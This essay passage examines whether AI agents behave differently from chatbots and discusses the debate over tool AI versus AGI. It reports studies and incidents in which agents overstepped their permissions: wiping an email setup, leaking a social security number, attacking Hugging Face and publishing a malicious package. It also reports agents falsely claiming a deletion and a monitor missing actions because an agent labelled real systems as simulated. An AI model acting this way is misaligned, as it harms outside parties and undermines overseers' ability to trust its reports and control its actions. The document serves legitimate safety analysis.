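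Other tests of real work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. In METR's November tests, models had to design evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff found none of them good enough, according to Faisal. The repair calculation suggests one reason. A poor research plan, unlike a program that crashes, produces no error message for the agent to act on. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that agents struggled where they got no clear feedback.

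The growth in horizons is still real, but a week of checkable programming differs from a week of an employee's ordinary work. An agent can improve enormously at checkable programming while making much slower progress at ordinary work.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

The formula pⁿ is also central to a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities in jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper gives dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, but those with at least 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did clearly better. If abilities appear like this, developers may not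 know what a larger model can do until they have built it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to copy the eight digits of a supplier's account number. As its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its chance of getting the whole number right rises from 0.4 to 6 to 43 per cent. A researcher who counts correct digits sees steady progress, while one who counts only perfect answers sees almost none for a long time and then a rapid rise.

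They tested this explanation in several ways. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump largely disappeared. When they used many more test questions, the smaller models got a few answers wholly right, but too few for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. Finally, they produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, which nobody had thought of as emergent, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

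Wei and colleagues had already warned in their paper that exact-match scoring could make gradual improvement look like emergence, and they showed that some models' predictions were improving steadily while their scores stayed flat. They doubted that this was the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which don't require getting a long answer right digit by digit. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

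Later work supports a position between the two. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, and only then began to improve. The change was more a bend in the curve than a jump, but it appeared even with smooth scores, so the choice of metric can't explain every late start.

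In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and found that the models began to succeed at a lower level of general ability than they otherwise would. From the size of this shift, they could sometimes predict when models without the extra training would begin to succeed, using models trained with as little as a quarter of the computing power. An abrupt change in performance can therefore be predictable, which removes one reason to find it alarming.

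Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump in the score is weak evidence of a jump inside the model. But it would be a continuum fallacy to conclude that nothing important changed for the model's users because the digits improved smoothly. A payment with seven of the eight digits right does not reach the supplier. For someone deciding whether to let the software pay bills, the harsh, all-or-nothing score is the relevant one. The contrast between models that can and can't do the job therefore passes the decision test, even though no particular model marks the boundary. The same is true of many other tasks, including writing a working program or a valid proof.

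For a developer who wants to know whether next year's model can pay bills, the count of correct digits is more useful, because it starts to rise years before any payments arrive. In some other tasks, partial success is worth nearly as much as perfection. A payment reminder with one misspelt word still works, so an owner who rejected every imperfect reminder would see a sudden improvement even though customers noticed hardly any change.

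## Does the same model behave differently when it acts instead of answering?

Before the owner of the bicycle shop lets a model send emails, they might test it in conversation by asking it to write a threat to a customer who owes nothing. The model refuses. If an agent were only a chatbot with slightly more reach, the model should also refuse to send such a threat once it can send emails.

If a model behaves differently when it acts than when it answers, the cause could be its dispositions, meaning its trained tendencies to respond to inputs in certain ways. It could also be the scaffold, which determines what input the model receives, or the permissions, which determine which of its requests take effect. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one at a time, but real incidents usually involve all three.

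### Refusals in chat, unsafe calls with tools

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), one of the first tests, gave models harmful tasks that needed several calls to simple stand-ins for real tools. It measured both whether a model refused and how capably it did the work. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (2024), Kumar and colleagues studied models that control a web browser and reached the conclusion in the title. (To jailbreak a model is to get it to do something its developers trained it to refuse.) In *SafeArena* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58 per cent of harmful web tasks, while one built on Qwen-2-VL-72B refused almost none. Much newer models have since appeared. Also, a refusal rate for agents alone doesn't show how the same model would have answered in chat.

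*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models on harmful requests, both in plain chat and with tools available. All six sometimes attempted a forbidden tool call after refusing in text. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) stressed safety. Rewording the system prompt changed the results by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

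Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used a similar design with five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model received 384 harmful requests in chat and again with tools, and fixed rules checked every tool call for forbidden actions. Their main measure is the share of refusals that failed to carry over:

(requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

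Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, or 52 per cent. The lowest share was 10 per cent, for Command R 7B. The system prompt made a large difference to most of the models:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe after refusal, neutral prompt | With a safety reminder | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
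| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Many refusals carried over, and for Gemma with a safety reminder nearly all did. Command R's low figures seem to reflect infrequent tool use rather than caution, since it called a tool on only 11 per cent of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions with tools named particular tools and the chat versions did not, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

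The system prompt is part of the scaffold, but there is some evidence that the model's dispositions matter too. Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside each of five models that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in chat. When tools were present, this activity was weaker in four of the models. In all five, unsafe tool calls were more likely when it was weak. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13 to 90 per cent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all.

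The gap between 10 and 52 per cent is a difference of degree, and so is any gap between a model's refusal rates in chat and with tools. But when a model fails to refuse, the consequences can differ in kind. The simulated tools in this study included one that changes a pupil's grade and one that starts a bank transfer, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to do these things.

### A robot arm

The gap is larger in current models. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, control of a two-armed robot. One of their five instructions was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" on a table that held a loaf, a knife and a baby doll. The other four sounded like chores but were dangerous, such as putting a can on a burner when the can held compressed air.

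The models refused 73 per cent of these requests when a user asked for instructions in text. In simulation, they refused 25 per cent when they had to write a program for the robot, and 19 per cent when they moved its grippers directly, guided by camera images. On the real robot, six of the models refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

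Two further conditions rule out simple explanations. When Sun and colleagues gave the models the same list of objects as in the text version, the models still refused only 18 per cent of requests, so the low refusal rate was not caused by a failure to recognise the objects in the images. Nor was it because a request to a robot sounds more innocent than a request for written instructions, since refusals rose to 84 per cent when a text prompt said that the model controlled a robot and asked for its plan.

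The causes varied from trial to trial. GPT-6 Sol never identified the doll as a doll, which is a failure of perception and gives little evidence about its dispositions. In the 174 trials where a model put the can on the burner, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in its notes, although the same models cite these hazards when asked in text. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll and stabbed it anyway. Stabbing a doll harms nobody, but the same model had refused to do it every time in text.

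The doll also produced the clearest case of models being more cautious when acting. Both Claude models complied with all ten text requests about it. On the real robot, the four models other than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol refused 70 of 78 doll trials, and those four included both Claude models. About half of the refusals that came before the robot moved were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant, a doubt that can't arise when the text says "baby doll". A chat test can therefore make a model look either less or more cautious than it will be when it acts. Each task was worded only one way, so different wording could change the exact rates considerably.

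### Six agents and twenty researchers

These tests give a model one request and record what it does. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead left six agents running for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, a virtual computer, an email account, access to a group chat and files that served as its memory. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

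An agent called Ash agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who was not its owner. The researcher then pressed it to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it asked for confirmation and then wiped its whole local email setup, which its owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger a social security number from its owner's email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when the stranger asked for that instead. Other agents turned brief requests into background processes with no end point.

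A plain chatbot couldn't have done most of this. It has no email setup to wipe, and nothing it starts keeps running after its reply. It also couldn't have leaked the number as Jarvis did, because it would have had the number only if the person in the conversation had supplied it. Jarvis had access to one person's email and could take requests from someone else.

The weaknesses behind these failures are less specific to agents. A chatbot can yield to an insistent user, refuse a direct request but grant an indirect one, or falsely report that it has deleted something. Shapira and colleagues argue that a false report is worse from an agent, because people and other systems may then act on a false record. They also think some failures will persist despite better engineering, because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and can't reliably tell whose instructions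 to follow. A chatbot that summarises a web page has the same problem, but it can't delete the user's files as a result.

Ash's case involved all three causes. The scaffold lacked a tool for deleting one email, the permissions allowed Ash to wipe the whole setup, and the model gave in to someone with no authority over it. A better tool or a narrower permission would have prevented the damage without changing the model.

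Some agents kept refusing requests when pressed. One would not forge the sender of an email, however the researcher reframed the request. Jarvis, which had just leaked its owner's email, refused to alter the stored messages, even after the researcher pointed out that it had the technical means. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not estimate rates, so the study shows that failures such as this leak can happen but not how often. The agents also rarely planned work for themselves and usually waited for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own.

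### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit known software flaws. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for information about how the test was scored.

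The permissions and the scaffold both contributed to the attack. The shared store did not keep the agents' activity separate, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and many agents had impossible tasks. But the instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task, and the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One continued anyway, reasoning that the task was impossible and "peers doing it". METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. At least one agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data.

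About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that refused every text request in the robot study. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warns that it may have described the agents too charitably.

A chatbot's developer can run a million conversations at once without any of them affecting another. These agents could read each other's messages, divide up the work and use passwords that others had found. This ability to affect one another is a new causal role, and it turned one agent's discovery into an attack by hundreds of agents.

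Claude models also entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents across seven runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours. The models were told to break into a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Such incidents were rare. Anthropic found the first three by reviewing 141,006 runs, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe beyond the fourth.

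Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so the permissions were a necessary part of the cause. But restricting access isn't a complete solution, because many useful agents need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

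The scaffold also affected how the models behaved. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the stop command did not work. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into someone else's system. In another incident, a research model lost its target and then attacked a neighbouring system. When Anthropic replayed that run with a working way to stop and no penalty for using it, the model stopped every time within four turns of losing its target.

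Anthropic tested the dispositions of different models by putting them in the same simulated situation, where the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of the company's production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in a way that encouraged cheating on tasks attacked in 38 per cent of runs. Since every model faced the same situation, the differences must come largely from the models themselves. The rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was fake.

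### Asking a model about its actions

The transcripts also allow a more direct comparison of what a model does with what it says when asked about it. In one of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model's reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission in 1.5 per cent of runs. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that it did not cover them.

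A judgement that the model could produce in conversation therefore had little effect on its actions until someone asked for it. The same information did change its actions when the scaffold supplied it. A notice that access was not permitted cut how often the model acted against the company from 69 to 23 per cent, and a firm note in the user's turn cut it to zero.

Anthropic showed the output of each tool call from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged 79 per cent of these outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled only 1 per cent as real. Part of this gap arises because only the fresh copies were asked whether the outputs were real. But that can't explain all of it, since the acting model's reasoning described 72 per cent of the outputs as part of a simulation.

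The earlier steps of the task seem to have changed the model's answers. When researchers paused the transcript soon after the model had committed to its plan and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. This share had fallen to about 15 per cent by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package. So a question asked in the middle of a long task can get a different answer than it would in a new chat.

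Reminders also wore off quickly. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to leave alone any system not named in its task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the message came immediately before its next turn, 55 per cent when it had taken one turn since the message, and 40 per cent when it had taken three.

In a plain chat, every reply directly follows a message from a person, as in the condition with the 90 per cent rate. An agent may take hundreds of turns on its own, and its own actions fill more and more of its input. A chatbot's earlier replies also remain in the conversation, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in its run, and a safety test of single questions and answers would never have reproduced those conditions.

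The shop's owner could compensate by having a second model watch the agent. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the agent had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results.

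## Does gradualness undo the distinction between tool AI and AGI?

If AI models are less careful when they act than when they answer, one remedy is to build AI that only answers. People proposed this years before ChatGPT under the name "tool AI", meaning AI that informs or assists people and stays under their control. Today people often contrast it with AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

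"Tool" refers to who acts on a system's output, while "AGI" refers mainly to how much the system can do. A system that answered every question as well as the best experts, and did nothing else, could be both a tool and AGI. So someone who says the change from tool AI to AGI is gradual may mean either that systems can gradually become more independent or that they can gradually become more capable, and each could happen without the other.

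### A map that doesn't drive

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, was that the group neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ask for another or ignore it.

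Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs that both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action and write a good display instead. He believed this would work even for AGI, and that a "tool-AGI" should be people's default picture of advanced AI.

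Karnofsky didn't need a sharp line to distinguish tool AI from AGI. If a tool lacked data, it could suggest how to collect more, and people could stop reviewing certain kinds of suggestions once those had proved reliable. He expected people to grant such autonomy gradually, one area at a time.

A comment on an online forum, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, asks how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with the same goal. If they differ only in who chose the goal, the machines may be the same inside. But Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by what happens after the calculation, so two programs with identical goals still differ if one displays a proposed bank transfer and the other makes it.

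Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Among other things, he argued that a powerful tool and a powerful agent would be much alike internally, since both need a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants and a way of searching for plans. He also argued that most software already acts without first suggesting the action to anyone, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. He did not argue that the line between tools and agents was too vague.

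His best argument was about how a tool displays its results. Google Maps can show a route on a map, but a tool that proposed a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer might have reasons that no human could check. Its designers might then tell it to choose explanations that people understand and respond well to. If it chose its words based on what users would do after reading them, it might tell them something false because the result would score highly. The program would then be steering its users, even though they would still carry out every action themselves.

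This shows that leaving out the execution step doesn't make a system safe, but not that every tool is an agent. A program can rank routes by travel time without considering which description would persuade the driver. Yudkowsky himself wrote of a "risk gradient" between actions that need human approval and actions that don't, which implies that the two carry different risks, though he admitted that he had made little progress on saying precisely what approval achieves.

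### Why people might stop using tools

Several readers of Karnofsky's essay made a different objection, that tools would not stay tools for long. The essayist Gwern developed it most fully in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The pressure he describes to turn tools into agents comes mostly from people who want faster and cheaper results.

His economic argument is that a person who checks each step becomes the bottleneck. If humans account for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast. Suppose the software takes time m for a job and the person takes time h to check it. Removing the person makes the process faster by a factor of

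(m + h) / m = 1 + h/m

If the bicycle shop's software takes a minute to write a payment reminder and the owner takes a minute to check it, removing the check doubles the speed. If a new model writes the reminder a hundred times faster, removing the check makes the process 101 times as fast. The check is as useful as before, but it now takes up about 99% of the total time instead of half.

The formula leaves out the harm from mistakes, which can be large. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose losses mounted before anyone could intervene, and finds such failures unsurprising in a business that can't keep many people in the loop. An owner should keep checking whenever catching mistakes is worth more than the time it takes.

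Sometimes, however, the person adds mistakes. In "advanced chess", humans and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly picked from the program's suggestions, and by Gwern's account, from around 2007 human errors, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. The programs had improved gradually, but the human's effect on the team went from helpful to harmful. That is a difference in kind, even if no single version of the software caused it.

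Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns better if it can choose what to do. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned from records of human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. An image classifier that can choose to train on more photographs of cats will learn faster than one that can't choose its training data. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

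Gwern's second argument uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choices about which part of an input to process and how long to compute. Such choices may well make a system more intelligent, but they aren't actions in the world like sending an email or moving money. A model can be trained by trial and error and then work only as a chatbot, which Karnofsky would still call a tool. So the argument gives developers a reason to use agent-like methods in training, but a much weaker reason to let the finished system act in the world.

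### A vague line and a slippery slope

The objection that competition will turn tools into agents doesn't depend on the line between them being vague, though people often treat the two claims as one objection. The competition objection describes a causal slope, a process that pushes people from one step to the next.

A slippery slope can exist without any vagueness. Whether a shop opens on Sundays is a clear distinction, but if one shop in a street starts to do so, its rivals may lose customers until they open on Sundays too. Vagueness can also exist where there is no slope. The word "heap" is vague, but nothing is pushing a pile of wheat on a table to grow.

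The causal slope also depends on a difference between tools and agents. In Gwern's argument, people switch to agents because agents can do something tools can't, such as finish a job while everyone is asleep. If there were no difference, nobody would gain by switching. Agents could be more useful without being more dangerous, but much of their extra speed comes from removing the person who would have caught the mistakes, which also adds danger.

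The claim that a tool is easy to turn into an agent is also a separate one. Loading a gun takes a few seconds, but a loaded gun is still very different from an unloaded one. Easy conversion makes a switch from tool to agent more likely because it takes little effort, but it is no reason to think that tools and agents are alike.

Pointing to clear cases is enough to answer the objection about vagueness, but answering the one about competition requires showing that the pressure is weaker than it seems or proposing a way to resist it. Karnofsky thought that a programmer who launched an agent to outrun rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution, and he proposed resisting the pressure with security measures against such launches.

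A slope argument can also show that someone will build a dangerous agent without showing that most developers will. Suppose that 200 developers could each build one, and that each has a 98 per cent chance of deciding against it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent, so someone will almost certainly build one, but on average only four developers will. That may be enough for a disaster if one such agent can cause it. The argument doesn't support Gwern's stronger prediction that people will systematically prefer agents to tools, which requires a pressure that works on most developers.

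### Services instead of a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler disputes how strong that pressure is. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, such as translation, design and testing, each with a bounded task. One would develop new services, so that together they could do anything people hope for from AGI. Some of the products would be agents, but nobody would need a single general agent with its own goals.

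Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe AGI agents, or between agents and non-agents generally. He concludes that researchers need to find out under what conditions a group of services might start to behave like a risky agent, not that the distinctions are useless. This is a sensible response to a vague boundary because it directs attention to the borderline cases.

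On competition, he separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. In missile defence or fast trading, people who insist on deciding for themselves will lose. Long-term plans for a company or country leave more time to decide, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people would give up little by keeping the final choice. They could also approve in advance a plan that allows very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does.

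The weak point is that the final choice may contribute little. Drexler suggests that a leader short of time could scan a menu of good options and make "a quick, gut choice". That leader keeps the authority to decide, but may contribute no more than the shop's owner who clicks "yes" forty times without reading. Drexler also thought that people's desire to build AGI would probably lead to it unless someone actively prevented it. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

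*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* compares these forecasts. For several years after 2022, Karnofsky's looked fairly good, because the most general AI anyone had built was a chatbot. The systems of late 2026 fit Gwern's economic argument better. People let coding agents run routine commands without asking for approval, and the best agents can finish software tasks that take a skilled person about a week. But Drexler would call most of this work tactical, so it hardly tests his claim that leaders will keep strategic decisions for themselves.

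### Three properties at once

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent AGI and encourage tool AI. He reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy (independence of action), generality (the range of tasks a system can take on) and intelligence (competence at those tasks), and he sees the danger in systems that are high in all three. A tool may be high in one or two, as long as people can control it. For example, an auction bidding program is autonomous but narrow and not especially capable, and AlphaGo is superhuman but plays only Go.

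This definition of AGI excludes a tool that only answers questions, because it lacks autonomy, so Karnofsky's "tool-AGI" would be a contradiction in terms. The two authors define AGI differently but may still agree about which systems are safe.

Aguirre acknowledges that his categories are points on continuous spectra. Autonomy, generality and intelligence all come in degrees, but their combination can still mark off something real. Suppose we score each property from 0 to 1, and a reasonable person could put the cut-off for "high" anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. A system that scores above 0.8 on all three is then clearly AGI. One that scores below 0.6 on any of them clearly isn't, even if it scores 1 on the other two. The rest are borderline.

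If systems were spread evenly over all possible scores, 0.8 per cent (0.2³) would be clear cases of AGI and 5.6 per cent (0.4³ − 0.2³) would be borderline. The remaining systems, nearly 94 per cent, would clearly not be AGI, so the vague boundary would hardly matter for them. But borderline cases would outnumber clear cases of AGI seven to one. Developers who are trying to build AGI will probably spend a long time working on borderline systems, where a vague definition helps least.

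Aguirre's definition, unlike a total score, doesn't require weighing autonomy against generality, because no amount of one property makes up for the lack of another.

This region of the chart isn't arbitrary, because each missing property leaves a check in place. If a system isn't autonomous, a person has to act on its output. If it is narrow, it can do harm only in its own field, and if it is weak, people can usually outdo it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had none of these limits. They needed skill to break in, breadth to switch from their assigned exercises to searching for information about the scoring, and autonomy to continue for hours without anyone's approval. AlphaGo is too narrow for such an attack, and a plain chatbot has no means to carry one out. The attack also depended on how OpenAI had set up the test, so the three properties alone were not sufficient.

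### Where the proposal needs a cut-off

Aguirre proposes to regulate systems by how many of the three properties are "strong". A system strong in one might need official approval of a safety case, depending on its use. A system strong in two would need registration and independent audits, and a system strong in all three would need a regulator's approval before training begins. A developer's duties therefore change when a property goes from almost strong to strong, so someone has to define where "strong" begins.

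Autonomy is the hardest place to set a cut-off. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it performs long tasks without much human oversight, or "can easily be made to". The last clause is wise because a developer could otherwise avoid the rule by selling the model and leaving customers to write the scaffold. But it makes the classification depend on both what the product does now and what someone could do with the model.

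He lists GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy. The agents of 2023 mostly got stuck, so GPT-4 fell outside the category because it lacked competence, not because tools were hard to attach. The models of late 2026 are much more competent, and attaching tools to them is no harder. If "easily" means what it seems to mean, nearly every leading chat model is now strongly autonomous, even one that a company offers only as a chatbot.

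Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on the particular product and its permissions, while whether it is AGI in Aguirre's sense depends largely on the model inside it. Changing a model's permissions can therefore turn a tool into an agent without bringing the model any closer to AGI. The three properties are also less separate than the calculation implied. Aguirre warns that greatly increasing one tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a highly general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

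He also suggests a sharp limit on computation. Governments would ban models that take more than 10²⁷ operations to train or 10²⁰ operations a second to run, until countries agreed to raise the cap. He calls computation a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. The flat ban therefore depends on a quantity that inspectors can measure. A system that is strong in all three properties but under the cap could still go ahead if its developer guaranteed that the risk of major harm was low enough.

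### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose keeping very capable systems out of the dangerous region by designing them without agency from the start. They think present training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. As an alternative, they want developers to build a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety.

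Bengio and colleagues go further than Karnofsky, who proposed having a program calculate the best action and report it. They want the system itself to be non-agentic, which addresses Yudkowsky's point that a powerful tool and a powerful agent would be alike inside. Whether anyone can build such a system that is as capable as today's best models is an engineering question, which an argument about vague boundaries can't settle.

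They also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail against other people's agents. Suppose it estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Its output then has an effect that no person has approved, which was one mark of an agent in the shop example. But it doesn't choose a series of actions towards a goal, and its estimates can only block an action or let it through, so it is a borderline case. A regulator who banned every system whose output takes effect automatically would ban the guardrail along with the agents it was meant to restrain.

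### Is AGI a milestone?

After OpenAI's model o3 revived the question of whether AGI already existed, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AGI should not be treated as an important threshold, because it does not mark a discontinuity in what AI systems are like or in their effects. In their view, if a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses and policymakers would have no reason to do anything differently.

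Their main reason is that inventions affect society slowly. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, they divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a legal research product built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the product. On this view, even a sudden invention would have gradual effects. In the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary of their view, AI's impact will depend on long-term diffusion and not on sudden breakthroughs.

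Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest that if AGI is so momentous, it should be obvious when someone has built it. This is a weaker argument, because important changes often pass unnoticed at first. Nobody recognises the first case of a new disease as the start of a pandemic. If AGI had no clear moment of arrival, it would be a poor milestone, but the world could still be very different after it.

Their conclusion, fairly read, is about milestones. They can accept that AI may eventually change society enormously and still deny that any particular announcement is the time to react. This part of their case is sound. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can make OpenAI $100 billion in profits (his essay says revenue). A declaration under such a contract would matter legally to the two companies, but a hospital or a school would learn nothing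 from it about what the system could do. The contract could also have specified the sum without using the term "AGI".

Critics have mostly attacked the broader view in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the same two authors. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that is true, it doesn't affect whether AGI is a useful threshold.

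*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* makes a stronger criticism. In an interview, Narayanan described a future in which chief executives could leave most of a company's big decisions to oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. The critic replies that such a system would be AGI, or very close to it, except that it could only answer questions. If that is right, Narayanan expects something most people would call AGI and avoids the word because the system is a tool. A company whose chief executive follows every answer may also behave much as it would if the AI ran it directly. Diffusion would still take time, since each company would have to decide how far to trust the oracle. But a company that already trusted one could adopt a better version the day it came out, so later versions may spread faster.

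### Tool or agent?

The four tests from the discussion of pseudoscience and species (clustering, prediction, decision and jump) give different results for the distinction between tools and agents than for the distinction between AGI and other AI.

Tools and agents don't form neat clusters. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked as a tool, and Yudkowsky thought most of it acted without asking. Both chose examples that suited them, and neither counted how many programs were of each kind. In late 2026 many products are mixed. A coding agent, for example, may run one command by itself and ask permission for the next, so single actions are much easier to sort than whole products.

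The distinction is more useful for prediction. If we know only that a system can't act without a person, we can predict that it won't send anything while its owner is on holiday, however capable its model is. The distinction also helps predict refusals, since the models in the robot experiments refused far fewer dangerous requests when they controlled the arms. We can't use it to predict whether a tool's advice will be good, or whether the person will read the advice before approving it.

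It also passes the decision test, because an owner has to choose whether to hand over the password to the shop's bank account. Karnofsky expected people to hand over autonomy step by step and never claimed there was a jump, so the existence of products at every stage between tool and agent doesn't refute him.

### AGI or not?

"AGI" is a less clear category. Today's systems are far ahead of people in some respects and behind in others, so they don't divide neatly into those below human level and those above it. The best agents excel at long programming tasks with checkable results but still fall short of an employee at much ordinary work. People also differ so much that, as Aguirre says, there is no single human level for AI to reach.

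Calling a system "AGI" doesn't allow many predictions either, because definitions of the term pick out different systems. A product could earn $100 billion without being an expert at much, and a system that outperformed every expert could earn nothing if it never left the laboratory. Even Aguirre uses two standards. His "full" AGI performs essentially all human intellectual tasks at the level of top experts or better, which no system of late 2026 has been shown to do. His rules for systems strong in all three properties require only expert performance across a broad range of tasks, which the best current agents may well achieve. A reader of his essay could therefore reasonably say that AGI has arrived or that it hasn't, depending on the standard used.

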